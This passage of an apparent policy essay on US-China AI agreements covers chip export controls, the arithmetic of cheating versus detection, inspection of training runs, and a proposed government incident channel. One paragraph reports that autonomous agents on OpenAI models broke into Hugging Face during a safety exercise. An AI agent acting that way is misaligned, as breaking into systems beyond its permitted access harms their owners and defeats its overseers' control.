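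Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argues that the United States would gain by selling China more chips. Nvidia would profit, which is a reason to discount his opinion somewhat, but the incentive constraint supports part of it. A seller can only threaten to stop sales it is making. Larger sales strengthen that threat but also make a breach more rewarding, and no one has good estimates of which effect is bigger.

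### Seeing a breach in time

An AI agreement would also be hard to monitor. American officials have struggled to track where chips go, which should be easier than finding out how people use them. Carnegie's article describes smuggling that moves to a new region whenever the United States tightens controls on the old one. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Blackwell chips that the United States bars from export to China. If this unverified claim is right, years of restrictions did not stop some of the best-known companies they were aimed at.

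Cheating can become worthwhile if it stays hidden for longer. Suppose an AI breach stays hidden for one extra year and the cheater gains 60 in each year before the other side notices. The cheater gets 60 now and 54 (next year's 60, discounted). Expecting discovery, it also cheats on trade in the second year and gains another 18, for a total of 132. It then loses both agreements from the third year on, a loss of 121.5, which is less than it gained. This agreement would therefore survive if inspections found a breach within a year, but not if they took longer.

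How quickly governments can notice a violation depends on what they agreed to limit. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity in one place or in closely connected places, so inspectors can measure whether it exceeds a size limit. Malaysia, which hosts many data centres, announced in November 2026 that they would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Under the new American rule, if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, its supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A promise to train AI "safely" gives inspectors much less to check, since a dangerous model and a harmless one may use similar machines.

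Smaller breaches would still go undetected. Developers may find ways to build more capable models with less computing power, and a fixed limit on computing power would then permit more dangerous models every year. Stricter monitoring would also produce more false alarms. A data centre that runs a weather model at full power might look like one that is training a forbidden system, and under a linked agreement that mistake would put trade at risk.

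### Governments promise and companies train

Governments sign AI agreements, but in most countries companies train the models. A company that breaks an agreed limit keeps the profit, while the penalty falls on all the country's exporters. The threat of a trade penalty therefore influences the company only if its government puts pressure on it. O'Keefe thinks his scheme would work best if private companies did most of the advanced work and governments regulated them in good faith. He doubts that both conditions will last, because governments may favour their leading companies or build military systems themselves.

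The United States already threatens governments over the conduct of companies in their territory. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions. This trade penalty for failing to police chips is the closest existing measure to enforcement linkage over compute, but it protects an American restriction that most of these countries never agreed to.

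Penalties aimed at companies avoid some of this trouble. The European Commission can bar one developer's model without affecting any other product from the same country, and the United States can similarly deny a single company a licence for rented computing. A threat against one company is also easier to carry out than a trade war, but it can't deter a government that trains its own models.

American companies also have a stake in chip sales. Nvidia loses revenue whenever Washington tightens controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has influence with the president. Huang resigned in November 2026 during a scandal over a data centre company that officials suspected of helping to divert chips to China. Trump helped to secure his return on 23 November, according to the Straits Times. Days before the Shenzhen summit, Trump had also put off tougher limits on chips, saying, "I do not think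 you want to insult China just before you get there." China would have reason to doubt that he would cut off sales over a breach of an AI agreement if the evidence were unclear and another summit were near.

### An incident channel in the middle of a trade dispute

The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, and the same officials lead both. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round. Taiwan's *United Daily News* (2026) reported that the next round was set for 27 November 2026, with preparations under way inside the trade consultation mechanism. If the tariff truce lapses in January 2027, the officials responsible for AI incidents will also be fighting over tariffs.

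The channel is meant to prevent the kind of misunderstanding that the cancelled maritime meetings were meant to avoid. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites the case as an example of what the two governments might need to report. If such agents broke into a Chinese network instead, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a break-in by an AI agent would probably trigger a notification.

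Triolo added that each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods if it protects sensitive information well.

Such a channel suits ring-fencing because nobody has much to gain by closing it. If it is worth 1 a year to each government and the discount factor δ is 0.9, a permanent channel is worth 10. A 20% chance each year that a trade dispute closes it for good reduces that to about 3.6. China's suspension of military talks in 2022 and arms control talks in 2024 shows that the risk is real.

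There is a case for keeping the AI dialogue within the trade talks, which bring senior officials together several times a year. The AI talks might not have started without them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that the relationship allows. Negotiators could write the rules in the trade talks and leave the channel's daily work to technical staff who take no part in tariff disputes. A written commitment to keep the channel open when other talks are suspended would be a small concession for both sides. China could still break off the channel, as it did the maritime meetings, but doing so would violate that commitment.
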